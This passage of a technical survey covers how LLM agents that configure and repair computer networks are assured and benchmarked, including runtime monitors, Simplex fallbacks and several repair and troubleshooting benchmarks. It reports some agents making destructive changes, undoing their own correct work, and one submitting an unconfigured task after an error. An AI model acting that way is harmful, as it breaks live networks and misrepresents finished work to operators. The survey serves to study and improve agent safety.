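It is tempting to conclude that dependence also pushes the agent's own success rate below 82%. If the reliability of each step stays fixed, the opposite is true. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the example of two steps that both succeed when the same coin lands heads. Each succeeds half the time, and so does the pair, although multiplying the two rates gives a quarter. For any two steps,

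Pr(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ here is the correlation between them. Positive correlation helps a chain of steps, because the failures fall on the same few runs. It hurts a gate, because a gate is only useful if it works on the occasions when the agent fails.

In practice, the reliability of a step changes during a run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in software engineering tasks, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average step accuracy in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. This may partly be because hard tasks produce more errors throughout, as Wang and colleagues point out about such data. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) partly avoids that problem by comparing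 repeated runs of the same model on the same task. It found that one step off the usual successful path raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next step would also be off it.

To isolate the cause, Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and planted mistakes in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more mistakes they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reason before answering did not show the effect, so it may matter little for current agents. But reasoning will not correct a wrong capacity figure unless the agent goes back and measures the link.

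How quickly a system recovers from an error matters most over long periods. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which an agent is clean, contaminated by an error or irreversibly failed. Using illustrative rather than measured rates, they give a clean agent a 3% chance of contamination at each step and a contaminated one a 5% chance of failure. With no recovery, the chance of avoiding failure for 100 steps is about 0.1. If a contaminated agent has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, that chance rises to about 0.6.

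The same model gives a rough estimate of how much persistent memory can reduce reliability. If the 100 steps in the version without recovery are divided into five tasks of 20, an agent that starts every task clean completes all five without failure 37% of the time. If contamination carries over from one task to the next, it does so 11% of the time. Clearing memory between tasks is a crude form of recovery, which an agent with persistent memory gives up in return for whatever benefit its correct notes provide.

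### Decisions that expire and loops that conflict

Belter and Głąbowski locate the difficulty outside the individual agent. Their proposal, dependency-aware runtime assurance, puts a layer between the controllers and the network that rechecks decisions as conditions change. They describe each control loop as

*CL* = (*G*, *S*, *A*, *D*, *P*),

which lists its goal, the state it observes, its available actions, its dependencies and its priority. A decision is more than an action:

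*d* = (*a*, α, δ),

where α is the set of assumptions that must hold for the action *a* to be acceptable, and δ is the set of resources, constraints and other controllers on which the decision depends. The decision is valid at time *t* when

Valid(*d*, *t*) = State(*t*) ⊨ α ∧ Dependencies(*t*) ≈ δ.

In words, the current state satisfies the assumptions, and the dependencies are unchanged or within acceptable limits.

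In one example, an energy controller decides during a quiet period to switch off a radio carrier. The decision is valid only if traffic stays low, the remaining capacity is sufficient and no other controller needs the carrier. Before the change takes effect, a capacity controller forecasts more traffic and requests extra resources. The first decision is no longer valid, although both controllers have worked correctly. The assurance layer ranks service above energy saving, so it keeps the carrier on at reduced power. It could also have delayed or rejected the switch-off, or reversed it if the carrier were already off.

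Two loops that share a dependency do not always conflict, but they need a closer look. With 40 loops there are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, so Belter and Głąbowski propose a graph of dependencies that limits the analysis to related loops. The analysis also has to fit within the control cycle:

*T*(decision) + *T*(assurance) + *T*(enforcement) ≤ *T*(control).

If the model takes 0.7 seconds of a one-second cycle to decide and the change takes 0.2 seconds to apply, the layer has 0.1 seconds for its checks.

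The hardest part is obtaining α, because a language model does not come with a list of its assumptions. Belter and Głąbowski suggest combining the operator's own rules, a snapshot of conditions when the agent decided, methods for explaining model outputs and a record of the conditions in which similar decisions worked. Where the list is incomplete, the layer might at first treat a decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay as they were. This rule would cancel a great many decisions if applied strictly, because traffic is always changing. Applying it more loosely requires someone to choose how much change the symbol ≈ allows, which Belter and Głąbowski's model does not specify. The model also has no general test for a conflict and no rule for ranking a radio goal against a cloud goal. They present it as an initial model and have not yet tested it.

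The formula can also miss errors in how an agent interprets intent, because it compares the agent's decision with the network and not with the operator's request. A 5% cut misread as 50% can therefore pass it, just as it could pass Bimo and colleagues' contract.

Combining agents can be dangerous even when their goals don't conflict. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can each be unable to reach a forbidden outcome alone and still reach it together. Suppose one agent can copy a customer's traffic to a diagnostic port, and another can connect that port to the internet. Neither can leak the traffic alone, so testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem. Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks sampled from public benchmarks included a step that needed several capabilities at once, though this figure doesn't measure how often such steps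 lead to harm. The remedy is to check the agents' combined permissions. A computer can do this quickly if someone has written down every rule about which capabilities enable others, but that is hard to do for a network with equipment from a dozen vendors.

Researchers on self-adaptive software had already concluded that assurance can't end at deployment. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) describes a process in which people and the system keep producing new evidence for as long as the system runs. One of its ten requirements is that the assurance argument must be updated before the system does anything the previous version didn't cover. This is especially hard for an agent to meet, because it can put together a new sequence of tool calls in seconds.

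### Simplex and the missing fallback

In the Simplex architecture, a monitor can hand control from an advanced controller to a simple safe one, so the advanced controller does not need to be verified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the monitor, the switch and the safe controller must be verified instead. The safe controller does not have to do the same job as the advanced one; for a delivery robot, stopping may be enough. Engineers first used the architecture to test new controllers safely on critical equipment and to update controllers while they were running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

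The monitor has to switch to the safe controller before the system leaves *R*, the set of states from which that controller can keep the system safe from then on. It therefore lets the advanced controller take action *a* only if *f*(*x*, *a*) lies in *R*. This condition does not depend on π, so the advanced controller can be a language model or anything else. But the engineers must know *f* well enough to predict the next state, and they need a safe controller for which *R* is large enough to be useful.

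Some network tasks meet these conditions. In the hospital example, switching every spare carrier back on uses more energy but restores capacity. An agent that tunes routes could give control back to the standard routing protocol, and one that admits new slices could stop admitting them.

Finding a safe fallback is much harder for network repair. A robot can stop, but a network whose configuration is frozen still receives traffic, and settings that worked at noon may leave it overloaded by six. Restoring an earlier configuration may also fail, because it may rely on a server that another controller has since moved. Belter and Głąbowski note that some actions, such as moving a running service, can't simply be undone and need a compensating action, and they list finding suitable fallbacks among the open problems. Operators also call in a repair agent when the network already has a fault, so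 undoing the agent's changes would bring that fault back.

Restoring the agent also has limits. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed agent runs, mostly on research questions. Restoring the agent's state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

Later versions of Simplex relax some of the original requirements. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the safe controller with checks during operation. It proves that the resulting system is safe and demonstrates it on groups of robots and simulated F-16 aircraft whose controllers sometimes issue unsafe commands. In the traditional design, the safe controller keeps control permanently after a switch.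 But *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) allows the advanced controller to return after retraining.

For systems with many controllers, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adds contracts, in which each component guarantees certain behaviour as long as its neighbours meet their own guarantees. This is probably the closest older answer to the problem of conflicting loops. However, it requires a statement of what every component assumes about its surroundings, and that information is hard to get from a language model.

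### Objections

One objection is that none of this is new. Weyns and colleagues' list of uncertainties in self-adaptive systems already included badly specified goals, automatic learning, decentralised control and parts with different owners. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a much older NASA system that polled network devices and adjusted their settings by rules. Spera concedes that the mathematics of unsafe combinations has long been familiar in logic and computer security. Even Belter and Głąbowski's carrier example works without a language model.

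The objection holds for conflicting loops and expired assumptions, which would also cause problems in a network run entirely by conventional programs. It is weaker for goals and tools. An engineer could read the NASA system's rules and see every correction it might make, and the designers of ENTRUST could leave the requirements to someone else. Neither is possible when an agent interprets its own requirements and composes its own actions.

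Another objection is that human operators are unpredictable too. Weyns and colleagues call human behaviour "intrinsically uncertain", and employers give engineers access to networks without formal proof of how they will behave. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a proof about π before an agent may do anything. A fairer test is to measure whether an agent causes more harm than people doing the same job.

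But employers manage human error partly by having a second person check risky work, which helps because the second person tends to make different mistakes. Lin and colleagues warn that agreement between agents may come from correlated errors. A reviewer built on the same model and the same notes may miss the same mistakes, much like the gate with the wrong capacity figure. An agent can also repeat a mistake on forty routers in less time than an engineer would take to finish two. The comparison with people therefore supports giving agents limited authority, but not as much as an experienced engineer has.

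The strongest objection to the pessimistic case is that a gate on the network's state can work without any analysis of the agent. Franco and Gershenson prove that no filter can block every program with a given harmful behaviour without also blocking others. A network gate's task is easier because it examines a proposed configuration of a finite network rather than an arbitrary program, and it may refuse some harmless changes. VeriFlow already checks invariants in this way. Kasneci and Kasneci likewise recommend that the model propose actions and separate software authorise them.

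This objection holds for invariants if every change passes through the gate and the gate gets its data from a source other than the agent's memory. An interpreter with its own credentials on the routers would break the first condition. The gate also has to recheck its approvals as the network changes. It can't check a goal that nobody has expressed as a property of the network, so the mistaken 50% cut would still pass.

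A gate also cannot make up for skill that the agent lacks. Zhang and colleagues write that verification, rollback and escalation "cannot substitute for inadequate control capability or operational knowledge". If an agent proposes only bad repairs, a perfect gate will reject them all, and the link between the two towns will stay broken.

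## Tests of turning intents into configurations

A gate can miss a misread request, so it matters how often models misread requests. Researchers test this by giving a model a request and comparing the settings it produces with some standard of correctness. The model usually has to turn a loosely worded request into exact settings.

An access control list is an ordered list of rules on a router. The router compares each packet with the rules from the top and applies the first one that matches. Suppose a clinic's list blocks the visitor Wi-Fi, then allows staff, then blocks everyone else. An operator types, "Allow web traffic to the booking server." The model writes one new rule, which could go in either of two places.

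| Order | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Permit web traffic from anyone to the booking server** | Deny all traffic from the visitor Wi-Fi |
| 2 | Deny all traffic from the visitor Wi-Fi | **Permit web traffic from anyone to the booking server** |
| 3 | Permit all traffic from staff | Permit all traffic from staff |
| 4 | Deny everything else | Deny everything else |

Patients at home can book under either reading, but a visitor in the waiting room can book only under reading A. The two lists contain the same rules, and a router would accept both.

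A configuration has a valid format if the device accepts it. Its behaviour is correct if the network then treats traffic as a written specification requires. Matching what the operator meant is a third, separate kind of success. Two configurations written for the same request can both have a valid format and each meet its own specification, but only the operator knows which one the request called for.

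### From comparing text to checking behaviour

Early work focused on errors in the model's output. In *What do LLMs need to synthesize correct router configurations?* (2023), Mondal, Tang and colleagues used a verifier to check the model's router configurations and gave the model feedback so it could try again. *NetConfEval* (Wang, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, included tasks such as translating specifications, generating API calls and writing low-level commands. The models mostly answered fixed questions rather than interacting with a running network.

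Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, object that such benchmarks are small and measure correctness indirectly, for example by similarity to a reference text. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (Alsamarneh and Alhussein, 2026) gives an example of how similarity can mislead. Two switch commands are identical except that one ends in "10" and the other in "1". The first allows ten hardware addresses to use a port and the second allows only one, yet a common similarity measure scores the pair 0.933 out of 1.

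Agents can write configurations that partly match a reference but rarely make the network behave as required. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had agents configure emulated networks over several steps, then used hidden tests to check how each network behaved. The weakest agent scored 0.51 out of 1 for overlap with the reference configurations but completed under 5% of the tasks. The strongest completed 85.2%.

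Behavioural tests can miss problems too. Liu and colleagues test for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly forbids it, so an agent could pass every test while exposing routes that the request didn't mention.

### Repairing a broken configuration

Cornetto, the benchmark by Protogeros and colleagues, checks behaviour on a much larger scale. Each of its 231 problems starts from a working network with the layout of a real one. The configurations are synthetic, because operators keep theirs private. The networks have 20 to 754 nodes and average 16,100 lines of configuration.

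The researchers then introduced faults from a library of 27 types. One type gives a router the wrong identifier for a neighbouring network, another gives the two ends of a link mismatched address ranges, and another changes a "permit" to a "deny". They applied 77 sets of faults, made up of the 27 single faults and 50 combinations of two to eight, to each of three networks, one small, one medium and one large. On average the faults changed 0.44% of the configuration lines but 6.8% of the properties describing how the network forwarded traffic.

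The model receives the network map, the configuration files and a list of the broken properties. Each property is a requirement that a router can reach an address range, cannot reach it, sends its traffic through a certain router, or spreads its traffic over a certain number of paths. The model returns a diagnosis and a set of edits, and gets one retry if software can't parse its answer. Batfish, a program that computes forwarding behaviour from configuration files, then simulates the edited network.

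Let *F* be the number of broken properties that the repair restores, *U* the number it leaves broken and *R* the number that it newly breaks. Then

fix score = *F* / (*F* + *U* + *R*)

regression rate = *R* / (*F* + *U* + *R*).

If a fault breaks 100 properties, and a repair restores 80 of them but breaks 25 others, the fix score is 64% and the regression rate is 20%. A repair is fully successful only if it restores every broken property and breaks no others.

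| Model | Fix score (%) | Regression rate (%) | Fully successful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8 | 8.6 | 25.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4 | 11.3 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2 | 13.9 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4 | 5.3 | 22.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2 | 3.5 | 24.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.2 | 5.4 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9 | 12.8 | 16.9 |

Two other models, Grok 4.1 Fast and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, had fix scores below 5%.

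The regression rate is a share of properties, so it does not show how many repairs broke something. Protogeros and colleagues write only that regressions "frequently accompany fixes". If the published rate is an average over problems, at least 8.6% of GPT-5.2's repairs broke something. The figure could be as high as 74.5%, the share of repairs that were not fully successful.

GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest regression rate, at 2.0%, because it changed little for better or worse, so a low rate is not always a good sign. Claude 4.5 Opus fully solved only about three fewer problems than GPT-5.2 and did much less damage elsewhere, so an operator worried about new faults might prefer it despite its lower fix score.

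The leading models did better when given the whole network's configuration than when given only the faulty files. Performance fell as networks grew. When there were more faults, models could more easily find at least one, but they often stopped there.

The models in the table had to repair the network without seeing the effect of their edits, and stronger models have since replaced them. Their success rates are therefore a poor guide to what a current agent could do over several steps. But the test was easier than practice in one respect, because the models received an exact list of what was broken, whereas an operator may have only a complaint that the video link is slow.

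### MeshAgent: learning the rules from sample queries

Cornetto applies its properties after the model has answered. *MeshAgent* (Zhou, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) also gives the model such properties beforehand. It writes Python programs that analyse or alter a graph of the network, for example to plan how to add a switch to a data centre. It doesn't write device settings, so its results apply mainly to analysis and planning.

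Software first lists the kinds of equipment in the graph, their attributes and which kinds contain which others. A language model then turns these facts into invariants, each consisting of an English sentence and a short test in code. One invariant is that a chassis contains switches and a switch contains ports.

Engineers then supply about a dozen sample queries with correct answers. When the agent gets one wrong, a language model examines the failure and drafts another invariant. An engineer reviews the draft before the agent tries the query again, because one wrong invariant can lead to wrong answers to many queries.

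When a new query arrives, the system selects the relevant invariants and adds them to the prompt. It runs the model's program in an isolated environment and applies the tests. If a test fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to five times. In one case, a model asked to remove a switch deleted it but left its ports connected to nothing. The invariant that no node may be isolated catches this mistake, even though the user never mentioned the ports.

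The system can also decline to answer. An answer that still fails the tests gets a confidence score of zero. Otherwise the score is

*S* = *wC* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *I*/*N*),

where *C* measures how consistent the model's outputs were, *I* is the number of correction rounds, *N* is the maximum of five and *w* is 0.5. The system withholds answers that score below 0.7. With a consistency of 0.9, an answer that took two rounds scores 0.75 and goes to the user, while one that took three scores 0.65 and does not.

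The invariants raised the share of correct answers on 240 queries from 74% to 91%, and raised accuracy on the queries the agents answered from 85% to 98%. The comparison agents could also withhold answers, so abstention alone does not explain the gain. Zhou and colleagues also report that with GPT-4o the system withheld every wrong answer, but this conflicts with their figure of 98.7% accuracy on the traffic-analysis queries it answered.

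They then collected 200 queries from 20 people, 15 of whom were interns. The system answered 85% of all queries correctly, and 96% of those it did not withhold. After they added invariants learned from the withheld queries, overall accuracy rose to 99%. However, they measured this on the same 200 queries, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. The system may still lack invariants that none of these queries violated.

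### Conflicts with existing rules

Operators may add a new access rule to a list of thousands, written by people who have since left. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Xumi, a system built to find conflicts before deployment. Ding presented Xumi alongside newer work in *Towards Intelligent Network Configuration Management with LLMs* at IETF 125, a meeting of the internet's main standards body.

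The obvious way to find conflicts is to look for rules that cover some of the same traffic and take opposite actions, but this raises many false alarms. Suppose the clinic has chosen reading B and the operator now asks to block visitors from reaching any server. The new rule seems to conflict with rule 2, which permits web traffic from anyone to the booking server. But rule 1 already blocks visitors, so their traffic never reaches rule 2.

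Xumi avoids this mistake by calculating each rule's truly matched flows, the traffic that the rule actually decides. If *R*ₖ is all the traffic described by the rule in position *k*, its truly matched flows are

*T*ₖ = *R*ₖ − (*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂ ∪ … ∪ *T*ₖ₋₁).

For rule 2, *T*₂ is everyone's web traffic to the booking server except the visitors'. It does not overlap with the new rule, so there is no conflict. Xumi also discards conflicts at router interfaces that the traffic never crosses. On synthetic networks with randomly generated rules, it identified the correct conflicts 3.3 times as often as the obvious method.

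When a conflict is real, the operator says in ordinary language which existing behaviour to protect. Xumi then writes exceptions for that behaviour and places them above the new rule. Ding and colleagues chose not to resolve conflicts with a fixed formula because the right choice often depends on business reasons that the rules do not record.

Requests are harder to interpret in larger networks, because the model needs a table that links names such as "exam areas" to addresses, and the table grows with the network. GPT-4o interpreted 98.5% of requests correctly for a campus network with 41 routers and 90% for a cloud network with 171. For a network with 1,026 routers, whose table was too long for the model's context, it interpreted 36% correctly. With corrections from operators, it got every request right within three rounds. With a simpler prompt modelled on NetConfEval's method, accuracy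 on the 171-router network was only 18%, so much of the performance comes from the instructions and examples given to the model.

Protecting an old rule makes sense only if someone knows why it is there. Ding also described an attempt to recover the purpose of such rules from address records, current configurations and the history of changes. The recovered purpose exactly matched the true one 71% of the time. That is accurate enough to give an operator a useful hint, but rather low for software that deletes rules on its own.

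Xumi assumes that the new intents do not conflict with each other. Two intents can conflict even if no access rules overlap, because there may be no state of the network that satisfies both. For example, the hospital's delay limit might conflict with a very large cut in energy use. *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks* (Hossain and Aljoby, 2026) proposes comparing each new intent with the active ones and referring unresolved conflicts to the operator. The paper is a research outline and does not measure how well this works. In Bimo and colleagues' demonstration, by contrast, the second request replaced the first.

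### Asking the operator

Overlapping rules are common enough that the clinic's problem matters in practice. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) examined 237 access lists from a large cloud network and found overlapping rules in 69, 48 of which had more than 20 overlaps.

The prototype, Clarify, has the model write the new rule without seeing the existing list. The operator checks a short formal summary of the rule, and Batfish confirms that the rule matches the summary. Another program then finds an example whose outcome depends on where the rule goes in the list, and shows the operator the possible outcomes. The operator can choose between them without reading the configuration. For the clinic, the question might be whether a device on the visitor Wi-Fi should be allowed to open the booking page.

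In the full method, each answer rules out half of the remaining positions. With *n* overlapping rules, the new rule can go in *n* + 1 places, so about log₂(*n* + 1) questions are enough. A list with 100 overlapping rules would need seven questions.

The prototype compares only the top and bottom of the list. Mondal and colleagues used it to build 14 routing policies for three routers in a small invented network, which took 17 questions. GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly the first time. The researchers call the work "only a toy demonstration" and have not yet tried it with working operators. The method also determines only where a rule goes. If the operator wrote "booking server" but meant the payment server, the operator has to catch the mistake when reading the summary.

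The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) likewise gives the model the job of resolving ambiguity and leaves correctness to other software. The system still needs a way to determine when to ask the operator for clarification, since operators who are asked about every change may stop reading the questions.

Alsamarneh and Alhussein trained a small model on commands for one type of switch and tested it on 198 requests graded by ambiguity. They had it translate each request up to 30 times and used the variation in the results to measure its uncertainty. Requests with more varied results tended to have more wrong translations. Uncertainty about values, such as a port number, tended to mean that the request had left one out, while uncertainty about command words suggested that the model had misunderstood the task. A system could use this difference to ask the user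 a specific question.

The measure is more useful for ranking requests than for deciding which are safe. Without extra context, the model matched the reference command only 20% of the time, and its confidence was off by more than half the scale on average. With a template of the correct command, it matched 67% of the time. The model also appears certain whenever it makes the same mistake every time. For example, if it always put the clinic's new rule at the top, this method would detect no ambiguity.

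### What the operator meant

Cornetto and NetConfArena score configurations by their behaviour, while Alsamarneh and Alhussein score them by exact match with a reference command. These tests can show whether a model met the testers' specification, but that specification may differ from what an operator wanted.

Test designers have good reason to remove ambiguity, because a question with two defensible answers is hard to mark. Reviewers for NetConfArena sent tasks back for revision until the intent was clear. *Towards End-to-End Network Intent Management with Large Language Models* (Dinh, Cherrared and colleagues, 2025) compares models' output with a configuration that a telecom expert designed. In the system it describes, a user can ask for a low-latency service in the Paris region, and a product catalogue supplies the limit of 10 ms. A model can therefore score high on accuracy by agreeing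 with the expert and the catalogue, even if the user needed 5 ms.

Time is another obstacle. In the MeshAgent study, participants took more than an hour and a half on average to write a correct answer to one of their own queries. The operator also doesn't always have a complete intention to compare the result with. For example, the person who typed the clinic's request may not have thought about visitors until someone asked.

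Researchers could measure more directly whether a configuration matches what operators want. They could ask operators in advance how the network should treat specific packets, hide the answers from the system and compare them with what the finished configuration does. This would take more of the operators' time than scoring against a reference, but it would reveal misreadings that scoring against a specification written by the testers can't.

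A configuration can also stop matching the operator's intent later. One of Xumi's example requests is to block ChatGPT in exam areas throughout May. If the university opens another exam hall halfway through the month, the rules still work as written but no longer do what the operator asked. This is called intent drift, and a test that ends when the configuration is ready can't detect it.

Hossain and Aljoby therefore separate properties a system might guarantee before deployment, such as valid syntax and no contradictions with existing intents, from those that need evidence from the running network. They expect drift to appear first as small, persistent changes in performance. When several intents share equipment, one fault can degrade them all, so their proposed system would try to predict failures and distinguish the cause from the intents it affects. They describe early results as promising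 but give no figures. Performance data would not reveal the new exam hall, however, because the network would be running normally. The system would need to get that information from the university's room bookings.

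## Tests of tool use and network repair

A repair agent's commands can make a faulty network worse, so researchers test such agents on emulated networks, which run real networking software on ordinary computers instead of physical routers and cables. The tester's program builds the network, injects a hidden fault and gives the agent a symptom and some tools. The agent's commands change the emulated network, so if it deletes a route, packets stop arriving. When the run ends, the program checks the network and discards it. The agent's mistakes don't affect customers, and the next agent can start from exactly the same fault.

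### Safety at every step

Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *NetArena*, mark each run separately for correctness and safety. Let *x*(*t*) again be the state of the network at step *t*, *T* the last step, *y* the target state and *C* the constraints that the network has to satisfy. Then

Correct = 1 if *x*(*T*) ≡ *y*, and 0 otherwise

Safe = 1 if *x*(*t*) ⊨ *C* for every *t* from 1 to *T*, and 0 otherwise.

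Here ≡ means that two states are equivalent for the task, for example because the same computers can reach each other in both, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The final state alone determines correctness, but safety also depends on every state before it.

Suppose a health centre's router connects reception, a laboratory and a pharmacy, each through its own port. Somebody has deleted the router's address on the pharmacy port. During the repair, any connection that worked at the start must keep working. An agent picks the wrong port, notices its mistake and recovers.

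| Step | Agent's change | Reception to laboratory | Reception to pharmacy | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None yet | Works | Broken | Met |
| 1 | Replaces the laboratory port's address with the pharmacy's | Broken | Broken | Violated |
| 2 | Restores the laboratory port's address | Works | Broken | Met |
| 3 | Gives the pharmacy port its address | Works | Works | Met |

The run is correct but unsafe, because the laboratory could not send results to reception until the agent corrected its mistake. Testing only the final state would have missed this interruption. An agent that made only the last change would score 1 for both correctness and safety. An agent that did nothing would score 0 for correctness and 1 for safety, so a high safety score alone does not show that an agent can repair a network.

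The constraint also has to allow for the original fault. If it required every connection to work, any repair that took more than one step would fail.

Zhou and colleagues apply the definition less uniformly. In their routing task, a change that fixes nothing lowers the safety score even if it does no harm. In their planning task, the checker examines only the network that the agent's finished program produces, so there are no intermediate states to check.

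In a published run from the configuration benchmark NetConfArena, the agent also made a mistake and recovered from it. It had to steer traffic for three ranges of addresses through four routers. It added a rule for one range to a router's port, then one for another range to the same port. The router replaced the first rule with the second without a warning. The agent noticed after waiting 30 seconds and checking the routes, and it restored the lost rule five turns after overwriting it. The run passed every hidden test.

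The agent recovered because it checked the network instead of relying on the router's acknowledgement. Liu and colleagues found that such checks made up 52–59% of the actions taken by agents built on the stronger models, not counting reading configurations and submitting. The agent built on the weakest model put much more of its effort into making changes.

### NetArena's tasks and results

NetArena has three kinds of task. In capacity planning, the agent writes a Python program that answers questions about a data centre or alters a model of it, for example by adding a switch. The model has 5,493 nodes and is based on data that Google released. In the routing task, the agent repairs a network with one router and two to four subnets, each with two to four computers. It sees which computers can't reach each other and issues one command at a time. The last task uses a demonstration web shop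 with 11 services on Kubernetes and 13 policies that control which services may communicate. The test software breaks a policy, for instance by changing a port number from 9555 to 8080, and the agent has to restore the connections.

Software generates the problems at random, which makes it less likely that a model has seen them in training. It also lets testers use enough problems to tell agents apart. For a success rate *p* measured on *N* problems, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

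*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

An agent that solves 24% of 150 problems could have a true success rate from 17% to 31%. With 2,000 problems, the range narrows to 22% to 26%. In the Kubernetes task, two agents looked about equally correct and safe on 150 problems, but one was noticeably less safe on 2,000. The larger sample makes the score more precise for this kind of problem, but a test network with one router is still unlike an operator's network.

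On large sets of realistic problems, the agents averaged between 13% and 38%, with some results as low as 3%. Zhou and colleagues also report an average correctness of 24%, with the best agent below 60%, and a figure of 44% in a comparison with other benchmarks. They don't explain how these averages relate to each other, but all of them imply that the agents failed more often than they succeeded.

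The five agents used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both released in 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Newer models may still make the same types of error. One agent assigned an address to a port before switching the port on, and another deleted a running copy of a service. In the Kubernetes task, agents using GPT-4o often rushed into unsafe changes, while others did nothing even when a safe fix existed.

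Training on the test's own problems made a large difference. A small model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2,000 planning problems of mixed difficulty, got at least 96% right at every level. The same model trained only on medium-difficulty problems got all of those right but failed on the hardest. A high score on such a benchmark could therefore reflect practice on similar problems more than general skill at running networks.

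More recent tests use different problems, so their scores can't be compared directly with NetArena's. Of these, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* is the closest to NetArena's Kubernetes task. It tests how well agents find the causes of Kubernetes incidents. Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, had the highest score, at 47%.

### Agents that undo their own work

*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) tested four models on three configuration tasks and two troubleshooting tasks in small emulated networks. An agent had up to 100 turns and 30 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded in 24% of its runs, and the other models in 5% to 12%. EvidenceNet, a test of coordination across domains, builds on this benchmark.

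GPT-5 succeeded 60% of the time on the basic task, 13.3% on the two intermediate tasks and 16.7% on the two expert tasks. The paper reports 75 runs per model, or 15 for each of the five tasks, which fits these percentages. But it also says each task was run 25 times, which would make 125 runs. With 15 runs per task, one more success on the basic task would raise its rate by almost seven percentage points.

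The researchers were more interested in how the runs went wrong. In what they call coherence collapse, an agent destroys settings that it had already got right. They also count a "meltdown" when a run shows any of five patterns:

- the agent issues the same command at least four times in a row;
- at least three of any five consecutive commands are destructive;
- the agent takes more than 25 turns while its score stays below 0.1;
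- it takes ten diagnostic steps in a row without changing anything;
- it submits its work with a score below 0.3.

GPT-5 had the highest meltdown rate, at 38.7%, even though it solved the most tasks. Llama 3.3 had the lowest, at 21.3%, but it gave up after 3.6 turns on average, so it had little time to do damage. The definition of a meltdown is also debatable, because an engineer might well inspect ten things before changing a working network. The rule can count both a cautious agent and one that keeps deleting routes as having a meltdown.

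Liu and colleagues describe some of the same failures in NetConfArena. One agent kept checking whether its routers had connected and ran out of turns before finishing the configuration. Another replaced the task's addresses with its own scheme, which was consistent but wrong. Letting a model reason at length before acting did not always help. With this option on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate fell from 85.2% to 73.8%. It sometimes sent several actions in one turn, which the test did not allow, and when it received an error, it submitted the task without configuring anything.

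Twabi and colleagues also test whether a configuration still works when software reapplies it, as operators do to correct settings that have drifted. In one example, the commands stop a router from looking for neighbours on any port, then allow it to look on one port again. This does no harm the first time, but the second time the router may briefly lose a neighbour it already had and drop traffic. The benchmark could miss this interruption because it waits for the network to settle before checking it. Checking safety at every step would catch the interruption only if the checks were frequent enough.

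### Choosing among tools

An agent chooses a tool by matching the symptom and what it has learned so far to the tool descriptions in its prompt. If customers complain of slow service, it might start with a connectivity test, then read packet counters, then turn on detailed measurements at one switch. It can write an invalid call, choose a tool that can't reveal the fault, or query the wrong device.

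*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) studied these choices with a benchmark called NIKA. It covers 54 kinds of fault, from failed links to attacks, and offers agents more than 30 tools through the Model Context Protocol. For each incident, the agent has to decide whether something is wrong (detection), where the fault is (localisation) and what caused it. The results below come from 150 incidents.

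| Model | Detection (%) | Localisation (%) | Cause (%) | Tool calls per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 68.7 | 55.3 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0 | 36.0 | 22.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11.7 |

Invalid calls were rare, making up 0.7% of GPT-5's calls and 1.6% of GPT-5-mini's, and most involved small mistakes in the arguments. Wang and colleagues credit the structured tool descriptions for the low rate, since earlier work had found many invented calls.

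The models differed more in which tools they chose. In its successful runs, GPT-5-mini mostly read basic network settings. GPT-5 also tested applications, for instance by requesting a web page. These tests matter because many of the faults slow a service without breaking its connection. Even GPT-5 often stopped too early when the symptoms were indirect. When packets were corrupted or a server was overloaded, it might conclude only that a link was unstable, although the error counters indicated a more specific cause.

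One of the tools that GPT-5 used more widely runs any command on a computer in the network. Replacing it with a list of narrow tools would make the agent easier to assure but might make it worse at finding faults. The study doesn't measure this trade-off, but testers could use its software to do so, because it lets them restrict which tools and devices an agent may use.

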